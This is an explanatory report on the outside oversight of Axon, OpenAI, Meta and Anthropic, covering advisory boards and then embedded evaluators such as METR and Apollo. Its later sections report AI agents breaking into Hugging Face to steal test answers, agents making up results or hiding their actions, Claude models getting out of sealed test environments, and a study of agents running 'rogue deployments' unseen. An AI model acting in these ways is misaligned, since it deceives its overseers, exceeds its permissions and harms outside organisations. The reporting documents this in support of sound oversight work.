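Axon makes Tasers, weapons that disable people with an electric shock, and is the leading US supplier of police body cameras. Its AI ethics board included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, helped run the board's meetings and published its conclusions, according to the group's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. In 2019, after a year of work, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras. It was particularly concerned that the technology performed unequally across races and genders. The board asked Axon not to develop products that match faces, and Axon agreed.

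Axon may not have given up much with that decision, since the technology did not yet work well and civil liberties groups were campaigning against it. But the board also influenced other decisions. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), former members write that Axon withdrew a new tool for collecting data from social media, supported laws to control licence plate readers and set up a group of community leaders to discuss its products. They chose these examples themselves, and they acknowledge that Axon rejected some of their other advice. Still, they can name particular products that the board influenced, which most advisory boards cannot do.

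Axon told its advisory board in 2021 that it wanted to mount Tasers on drones and robots, according to the Policing Project (2023). It proposed a narrow pilot in which police would use a drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. The board spent more than a year considering the proposal. It commissioned a review of research on whether Tasers lead police to use force more often, and the evidence was mixed. It also drew up safeguards, including a ban on autonomous weapons and a requirement that legislators approve the drones before any police force used them.

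In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even the narrow pilot. The Policing Project explains that members took seriously the chance that the drone would save lives, and that Axon was willing to adopt meaningful safeguards. The majority thought the safeguards would not be enough, because some police forces did not enforce their own policies.

Later that month, a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced a plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, alongside cameras that would stream live video. The board had never considered this use. Before the announcement, its members had pleaded with Axon to hold back. Nine of the 12 resigned four days after it.

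Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reports that Axon paused the project and said it had meant to start a conversation. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, called it unfortunate that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, counters in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* that Axon would need a couple of years to produce anything, so it could have waited for its own board.

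A private vote had failed to restrain Axon, but the company backed down within days of a public dispute. The resignation of nine ethics advisers probably contributed, because it would be hard to explain to a city council considering buying Axon's cameras. The announcement had also alarmed other people, so the resignations were not the only reason.

However, members can resign only once. The Markup (2023) reported that Axon was again promoting armed drones by January 2023 and later bought a company that makes military drones. In December 2025, Axon returned to face recognition. The Associated Press, in Sentinel Colorado, describes a trial in the Canadian city of Edmonton, where about 50 police officers wore cameras that checked faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. Staff reviewed the matches later, and officers did not learn of them on the street. According to Biometric Update's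 *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, a fault stopped the matching for a week, and the police were expected to report on the trial before going further.

The trial did not necessarily contradict the board's advice. The board had said that face recognition should stay off body cameras at least until it was far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups. Smith says the technology has become significantly more accurate, but Axon acknowledges that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, which was one of the board's original concerns. Friedman wants Axon to publish its test results. Most of the people who set the board's condition had left by the time Axon returned to face recognition, so they were not there to judge whether Axon had met it.

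### OpenAI's council and the erotic mode

OpenAI introduced eight experts, most of them specialists in psychology, mental health or children's development, in its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). They would advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings but added that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". The announcement does not mention pay, and it does not promise to publish the council's advice or respond to it publicly. By June 2026 it listed six members, without explaining the change.

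Some members had already advised OpenAI on which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. The company brought a specific question to people who knew the subject, and it did so before release. OpenAI says their feedback changed the tone of the messages, but it is the only source for their influence.

The erotic mode, which OpenAI called "adult mode", was a harder test because the company had already announced it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it on X within hours of the council's introduction and without warning staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) covers the later decisions, drawing on the Financial Times.

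| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | OpenAI introduces the council. Hours later, Altman announces erotica for adults, planned for December |
| By the end of 2025 | OpenAI moves the launch to the first quarter of 2026 |
| January 2026 | The council unanimously opposes the plan. OpenAI has already told members that it intends to go ahead |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones the launch again |
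| 25 March 2026 | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has shelved the plan indefinitely |
| September 2026 | The mode still has no launch date |

The council objected that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to get access. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach".

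OpenAI had already written about emotional reliance in 2024, and its own staff had warned that the erotic mode might lead to compulsive use and displace real relationships. The council added a judgement from specialists that the danger was serious enough to justify stopping the project. OpenAI had chosen the council's members itself, so it could hardly dismiss them as habitual opponents.

The eight members' unanimity is somewhat weaker evidence than eight independent judgements would be, because most of them worked on mental health or child development and may have made the same errors. A specialist in sexual health or free expression might have disagreed. Altman argued that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". An adult who wants to write erotica and would not be harmed by it can reasonably object if the company refuses because other users might be.

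#### Why the launch stopped

OpenAI's software for estimating users' ages was at times classifying about 12% of minors as adults (The Next Web puts it at about 10%). With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that would have given some 12 million minors access to adult mode, though not all would have used it. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI told the Journal its system met industry standards and that no system would ever be completely foolproof. This is true, but it leaves open how many errors OpenAI would accept. Even a system that misjudged only 1% of minors would let in about a million. OpenAI could make the system stricter, but that would lock out more adults.

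The age checks are a plausible reason for the missed launch dates, but OpenAI gave others. In early March it said it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users. Later that month it told the Financial Times that it would do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any decision. The subject of that research closely matches the council's first objection, and the research would be needed even with better age checks, because adults can become dependent too.

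But other people had also objected. Staff questioned whether erotica suited OpenAI's mission. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for so little gain, and The Next Web suggests that their concern may have been decisive. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), which summarises the same Financial Times report, attributes the decision to staff and investors and does not mention the council.

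The order of events also makes it unlikely that the council's private advice was the main cause. The first delay came before the January meeting, and OpenAI intended to continue whatever the members said. But the Journal revealed their opposition in March, shortly before OpenAI shelved the plan, and staff and investors who already had doubts could then point to the company's own experts. The age checks probably did more than the council to delay the launch, though the council may have helped make the delay indefinite. Outsiders can't measure either effect without OpenAI's internal records.

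*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a September article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that OpenAI was still considering a mode for adults and that ChatGPT's existing restrictions on erotic content still applied.

### Are boards just for show?

In February 2026, a month after the council had opposed the erotic mode, OpenAI published *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). It said the company was "working closely" with experts from the council and would soon let adults name a trusted contact to alert if they seemed to need support. The post also discussed lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health. Even if everything in the post was accurate, it would have left a misleading impression, because it didn't tell readers that all of these respected specialists had opposed a product OpenAI was preparing.

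Axon gets credit from its advisers in a similar way. In December 2026 it announced that a Canadian police force had bought its record-keeping software. The standard company description in the press release mentions Axon's "independent Ethics & Equity Advisory Council", but the release doesn't mention any advice the council gave on that software. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) announces that Axon has resumed testing the technology, yet presents the 2019 pause as evidence of the company's ethics, writing "we said no". Axon evidently still benefits from the good advice it received then, although it has changed course and most of the people who gave the advice have quit.

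Board members also have leverage, because a company that benefits from using their names loses that benefit when they leave. But they can use that leverage only if they can disagree publicly. Axon's board had another organisation to publish its conclusions, and its members explained their resignation in detail. OpenAI's council had no publicly known arrangement of this kind, and its most important advice came out through a newspaper.

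A sceptical reader could therefore ask a company for an example of its board opposing a plan, and how the company responded. Axon followed its board's advice in 2019 but went against it in 2022. If a company has no example, its board may rarely object, or the company may not disclose the objections.

### The mathematicians who would not be OpenAI's board

In September 2026, OpenAI said that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems, but did not reveal which ones, and mathematicians objected. OpenAI approached some of them about forming an external advisory board but, with OpenAI's agreement, they set up their own group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid, publish their recommendations and will advise any AI company whose models are likely to have a significant effect on mathematics.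 The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, supports the group.

Mathematicians worried about AI's impact on their profession, including who would get credit for ideas and whether anyone would understand proofs that no person had written. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) drew on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. The group first asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders could not use, then set out how companies should publish results if they did so anyway.

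A week later, OpenAI released 722 papers and said the group's recommendations had informed the release. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describe what the release included, so readers can compare it with the group's advice.

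| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Said it would continue |
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Did neither |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries for selected problems |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Published estimates of computing use, including an average |
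| Reveal how many similar problems the model failed to solve | Said it had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Have computers check the proofs as far as possible | Released many checked proofs and promised more |
| Use a scholarly archive that no AI company controls | Used a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with rules for revising and citing papers |

OpenAI at least partly followed much of the advice on presentation, but rejected the request that would have required the greatest sacrifice. Some of the advice it followed was useful. For instance, knowing that the model attempted about 4,000 problems helps readers judge how often it succeeds. However, The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, a group that opposes AI in mathematical research, accused OpenAI of ignoring the advice's central premise.

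Martin Hairer, one of the nine, had expected some of this. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), he wrote that companies could ignore the group and would try to use its statements for publicity. He joined anyway, partly because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about bad practice after refusing to describe better practice. One reader replied that if the companies had been interested in the usual standards, they could easily have hired academics to teach them. Hairer also acknowledged that the nine were not a representative sample of mathematicians. Independence from a company did not solve that problem, although the survey may have reduced it.

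### Boards that can bind a company

Unlike AGMAI, Meta's Oversight Board can make some decisions that bind the company. Meta launched it in 2019 to review decisions about content on its social networks. If the Board decides that a post should stay up or come down, Meta has to comply. The Board also makes broader recommendations, which Meta can refuse.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that AI companies need something similar. Both sit on the Board, so they have an interest in its reputation, but their proposal is specific. The overseers would have:

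- funding that the company could not take back
- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for good cause
- members from around the world
- a defined remit, with standards that the company could not change whenever it liked
- the power to make some binding decisions
- a public response from the company to all their decisions and recommendations, along with published reasons for the decisions

These terms address most of the weaknesses in OpenAI's council. In January 2026, a council with these terms would have published its reasons for opposing the erotic mode, so investors and staff would not have needed to wait for a leak. OpenAI would also have had to respond to those reasons.

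Yoshino and Lemos report that the Board has made more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations, wholly or in part. That is impressive for advice Meta was free to reject, but the figure is the Board's own count and gives every recommendation equal weight. OpenAI would get a respectable score by the same method for its response to AGMAI, even though it refused the main request.

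The Board is also slow for the size of its task. Its 200 decisions average roughly 30 a year, while people post on Meta's networks every second. The Board does not have to read everything because each decision can guide later ones, but relying on past decisions works less well for a product that changes every few weeks. Yoshino and Lemos reply that legislation is even slower.

The Board's binding power would also need redesigning for AI. Meta can restore or remove a single post, but a chatbot conversation is private and has usually finished by the time anyone complains. A ruling on one reply also would not change how the chatbot treats the next lonely user. An AI board would have to rule on a feature or a launch, so it would need much more information about the company's plans. Its rulings would also affect the company's income much more, so companies would probably resist it.

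Company funding is another problem. Meta finances the Board through a trust so that it cannot take back money already given, but the Board will eventually need more, and members who want it to survive may be reluctant to antagonise Meta. The members are also unelected. Altman defended the erotic mode by writing that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world", and the same objection would apply to an appointed board with a veto. It might be enough to let a board delay a launch for a few months and require a public answer from the company, which would still make the final decision.

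Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, appoints members of the board of directors. By July 2026, its appointees held a majority of seats. Directors have powers that ethics advisers lack, including the power to replace the chief executive. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance its mission against profit.

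Yoshino and Lemos call the Trust "genuinely innovative" but criticize its near-total secrecy. They write that its governing agreement is not public, that trustees serve one-year terms, and that few people understand shareholders' powers to override the Trust. A one-year term gives whoever controls reappointment an early chance to drop a critic. If shareholders can overrule the trustees on an important question, the Trust's majority may matter least when the company's financial interests conflict most with its mission.

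Even with secure powers, the Trust could influence any particular product only indirectly. If the trustees thought a new companion chatbot would harm lonely people, they would have to persuade the directors they had appointed, or wait to replace them. The directors would then have to press the chief executive to overrule the product team. That could work if the company were abandoning its mission over several years, but probably not if a feature were due to launch next month. The trustees would also have to know about the feature, and they would likely depend on the company to tell them, much as an unpaid adviser does.

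## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

Evaluators with a company laptop and access to internal records can look for themselves, unlike advisers, who depend on what the company tells them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies, though on quite different terms. Anthropic calls these outsiders embedded evaluators, and OpenAI calls them embedded assessors.

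### From testing models to examining companies

Outside evaluation used to mean testing a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it had outside teams examine whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, help plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks.

A company's staff may use a model for months before its release to write code and run experiments, with access to internal computers that no customer would have. A test shortly before release would come too late to prevent any damage the model does during that time. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. According to its *Updates*, METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage AI's risks.

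Testing a model also reveals little about the company's precautions, such as who watches its AI agents and who can stop them. If a model behaves badly, the cause may lie in how the company trained it, which outsiders can't discover by asking the model questions.

METR therefore tried assessing companies instead. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. The report examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company has a new model to release.

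In July 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents it was using internally had, without being told to, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Testing a finished product could not have prevented this, because the agents did it inside the company. There had been earlier signs of trouble, but they were in a technical report and were easier to ignore than a break-in at another company. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by making up results or hiding what they had done.

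Within about a week, METR called for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Investigators would ask which safeguards had been active, whether the agent had tried to deceive people, and what in its training might have encouraged it. They would need to run the model themselves and examine its training data. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' real systems.

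On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators as a first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too. METR had been arguing for deeper access for some time before the incident, but the incident made the idea much harder for the companies to turn down.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic announced its arrangements, which have three tiers of evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and nearly as much access as an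 employee. METR, with a team of six, is the only one so far.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, each of which has its own question:

- Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for successful results.
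- Transluce will judge the quality of the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether trained models behave as intended, and whether those tests cover enough.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with OpenAI's terms. Reuters and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe the Anthropic terms, and the newsletter thezvi quotes many of OpenAI's.

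| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models | The models, training records and test results that OpenAI agrees are needed for each question |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and may suggest others |
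| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own proof for anything it learns from staff. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how this affects its report |
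| Duration | No end date announced | Four months for Apollo, and six weeks for Transluce with about eight more planned in 2027 |

The rules on talking to staff could make a large difference. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI knows that a team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, and wants to tell Apollo. If the engineer is not on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, and an engineer afraid of annoying a manager would probably say nothing. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can listen but can't publish the claim unless it finds independent proof or OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

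At Anthropic, the engineer could talk to METR, since nobody has to ask for permission first. That wouldn't guarantee that anything came of it, and some employees will still be reluctant to criticise their employer to an outsider.

#### The promise of employee-like access

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said the arrangements were much narrower. Only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thought interviews mattered because employees "help you find your blind spots".

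Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed in October also thought the company had backed away from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access shortly before the dismissals. Balesni had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and can use a process to get statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

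Standards are lacking, but that doesn't excuse much here, because Altman had set one by making the promise, and Anthropic had published a much more generous arrangement a month earlier. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

A narrow question still has some advantages. Apollo has broken its question into four claims it can check: that training did not reward subversion, that tough testing does not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Six people are more likely to finish checking these claims in four months than to form a reliable view of the whole company. Apollo has also promised to list the questions it could not assess.

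However, as with invited red teaming, a company that helps choose the questions may leave out problems it would rather not discuss or has never thought of. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, though an embedded evaluator is unusually well placed to check this.

The evaluators mostly study whether AI systems will obey their developers, and SecureBio studies biological and chemical weapons. Neither company's arrangement is designed to find out how chatbots affect marriages, schools or friendships. An embedded psychologist could learn far more than an outside researcher about users' attachment to chatbots, because the company can see how often people come back and what they say. But that would require customer data, which Anthropic withholds even from METR. Privacy is a good reason to withhold it, though a company could address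 some of the privacy concerns by giving evaluators statistics instead of conversations.

### A disagreement about the pace of research

METR's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 are the best documented case of outsiders challenging a company from the inside. The two organizations disagreed about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research leaves everyone, including people outside the company, less time to notice problems and prepare for the next model.

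#### A survey of 16 employees

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable one, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Claude had become too good at most of the tests meant to measure its ability to do this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

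METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found several faults in the survey of 16 employees. The lowest probability they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen this option, and the result would have looked reassuringly unanimous. The survey's title and wording also suggested that Anthropic hoped to rule out the danger.

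Five of the 16 employees had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant, but did not ask those who had given reassuring answers. It then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

Anthropic had tried to show that AI could not fully automate research. METR's most important objection was that this was not enough, because progress could still become dramatically faster if AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

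METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of its own tests of Claude and because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of science. By checking the reasoning as well as the conclusion, METR found weaknesses that a check of the conclusion alone would have missed, and that could lead to a wrong answer about the next model.

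Anthropic received a list of these disagreements in March and planned revisions. METR then wrote a second version of its review that accounted for the planned changes and dropped two criticisms, including the one about the miscounted employee. METR kept its criticisms of the small sample, the crude answer options and the gap in the argument. The planned revisions therefore made the report more accurate but added little support for its conclusion.

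#### The August report and METR's estimate

In its next risk report, published on 14 August, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

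From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. On 5 November it published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times as fast, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

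The main measurement behind this came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Its scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR could include three models that had finished training since July and that the public had never seen. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 without the newest models. Adding them changed the estimate by much less than its margin of error, but without them outsiders would have had a weaker case that the acceleration was continuing.

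In informal polls, company employees using the latest model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees had given them little thought and because a programmer who writes code faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could exaggerate progress on other work.

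METR published a review of the August report the same day. It compared the public version with a private one and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Readers can't tell from the published figures alone whether Anthropic's statement in August was wrong. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without that extra help would have been 1.2. The help therefore multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which is less than double. But AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025, so its full effect would be larger, and the pace of research is not quite the same as the pace of improvement in test scores. METR had information beyond these figures, but most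 readers have to trust its conclusion.

#### Who changed whose mind

The possibility that METR raised in May, and accused Anthropic of overlooking, was close to what happened. By METR's own later account, most of the acceleration came from AI assisting researchers who remained in charge. But METR had not expected the effect to be so large so soon. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one METR researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Even specialists again found it easier to identify an effect than to judge its size, and seeing the internal data helped them judge the size.

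Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. When METR's report came out, Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff, said Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

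METR may well have contributed to the admission, because Anthropic would have found it awkward to tell investors that it was below the threshold days after METR had published evidence of a doubling. But on the day of METR's report, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, had said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the company would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood on the policy. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a separate reason to be open about its risks. Outsiders can't tell from the dates alone which of these mattered most.

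METR's influence on the public record is easier to establish. It got a miscounted answer corrected and gave the public an independent estimate that drew on unreleased models, though it had no power over the pace of research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), which quotes McCandlish in full, shows that METR did this through a project separate from the embedded evaluation. The six embedded evaluators work apart even from METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other matters. METR's work on the separate project is therefore evidence of what deep access can achieve, but it does not test the new arrangement.

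### How independent the evaluators are

#### Choosing and paying them

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, so they can pick critics they find reasonable, and the critics know this. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company also has a reason not to embarrass it. All four of OpenAI's assessors are credible, but OpenAI had reportedly considered buying one of them, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire is said to have refused.

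METR takes no money from AI companies and does not accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It says its income is mostly donations, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does accept a large amount of free access to companies' models, which it needs for its research. Free access ties METR to the companies much less than a fee would, although a company could still make METR's work harder by withdrawing it.

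Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and pays the firm directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company they do other significant business with. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include financial and operational independence from Anthropic. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but the people who run the joint business are unlikely to welcome a damning report from their colleagues.

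#### Keeping the door open

METR is unusually frank about needing companies to give it access again, a problem that donations cannot solve. In its report on the four companies, METR explained that it had let any participating company withdraw quietly before approving the use of that company's private information. Readers therefore can't know whether another company took part and withdrew because it disliked METR's findings.

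METR objected to redactions only when it considered them quite important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out a weak claim is usually good practice, but a customer or legislator might want those comparisons. METR had a reason to avoid them that was unrelated to accuracy, though it stands by its conclusions.

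Its rights have improved, however. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February report, though it did not ask for any redactions. By October it had given up any veto over the embedded team. The negotiations seem to have been difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both had promised editorial independence in September. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

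#### Redactions

In November, Anthropic made heavy use of its right to redact. METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger.

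That is a serious argument, because evidence of risk can itself be a trade secret. If progress doubled because of a new training method, an evaluator can't explain the increase without revealing the method. But the argument is also convenient for Anthropic, and readers can't check how often it applies. One remedy would be to let a second organisation see the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agrees with the first evaluator.

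Companies can also influence a report without deleting any facts. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, drawing on Reuters, reports that OpenAI removed private information from the report on the Hugging Face incident and also changed its structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said the edits left their main conclusions intact. Still, readers often remember a report's emphasis better than its details, and they can't see a change in emphasis as they can a redaction.

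The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, since METR works with several competitors. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident. Some of the precautions under discussion would have drawbacks. For example, if a company employee sat with the evaluators as they worked, other staff would be less likely to tell the evaluators anything awkward.

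#### Six people and a large company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

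In a hypothetical company, 4,000 employees each write two documents or long messages every working day. Over 200 working days, they produce 1.6 million. Six evaluators who each read 40 a day would read 48,000 of them, or 3%. If ten of the documents mention a particular problem and the evaluators choose what to read at random, they have about a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the ten.

Evaluators can narrow their reading by searching, using AI to sort documents and asking people where to look. One employee who points them to the right folder may save them months of reading. This is another reason why limits on talking to staff do so much harm, particularly to a small team.

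Adding evaluators would help less if they all looked for the same things. METR helped develop the idea behind the companies' safety policies, in which a company commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. It therefore knows those policies very well, but it may be less likely than an evaluator who had no part in that work to ask whether they leave out something important. Someone who had worked in a school or a family court might read the same files at Anthropic and notice different problems.

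### What laws and promises require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose risks on a very large scale, as well as running their own tests. A company can skip the outside test if it can show that its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators, who are in short supply, and found none.

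The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. But the EU's AI Act is binding, and signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The code's requirements concern tests of models, so a company could meet them without giving any outsider a desk, a Slack account or a chance to talk to an engineer.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much they involved outside evaluators. A company could apparently meet this second requirement by reporting that it involved none.

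The law's definition of a catastrophic risk includes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that slightly harmed a million friendships would not qualify, because the harm would not come from a single incident and would have no obvious dollar value.

In the White House accord of September 2026, companies promised independent checks on their safety. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. The accord is voluntary and does not specify how evaluators should work. OpenAI could therefore present its four agreements as supporting its accord commitments, even though the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. More than 200 scientists and researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent checks, broad access and protection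 for evaluators from company retaliation.

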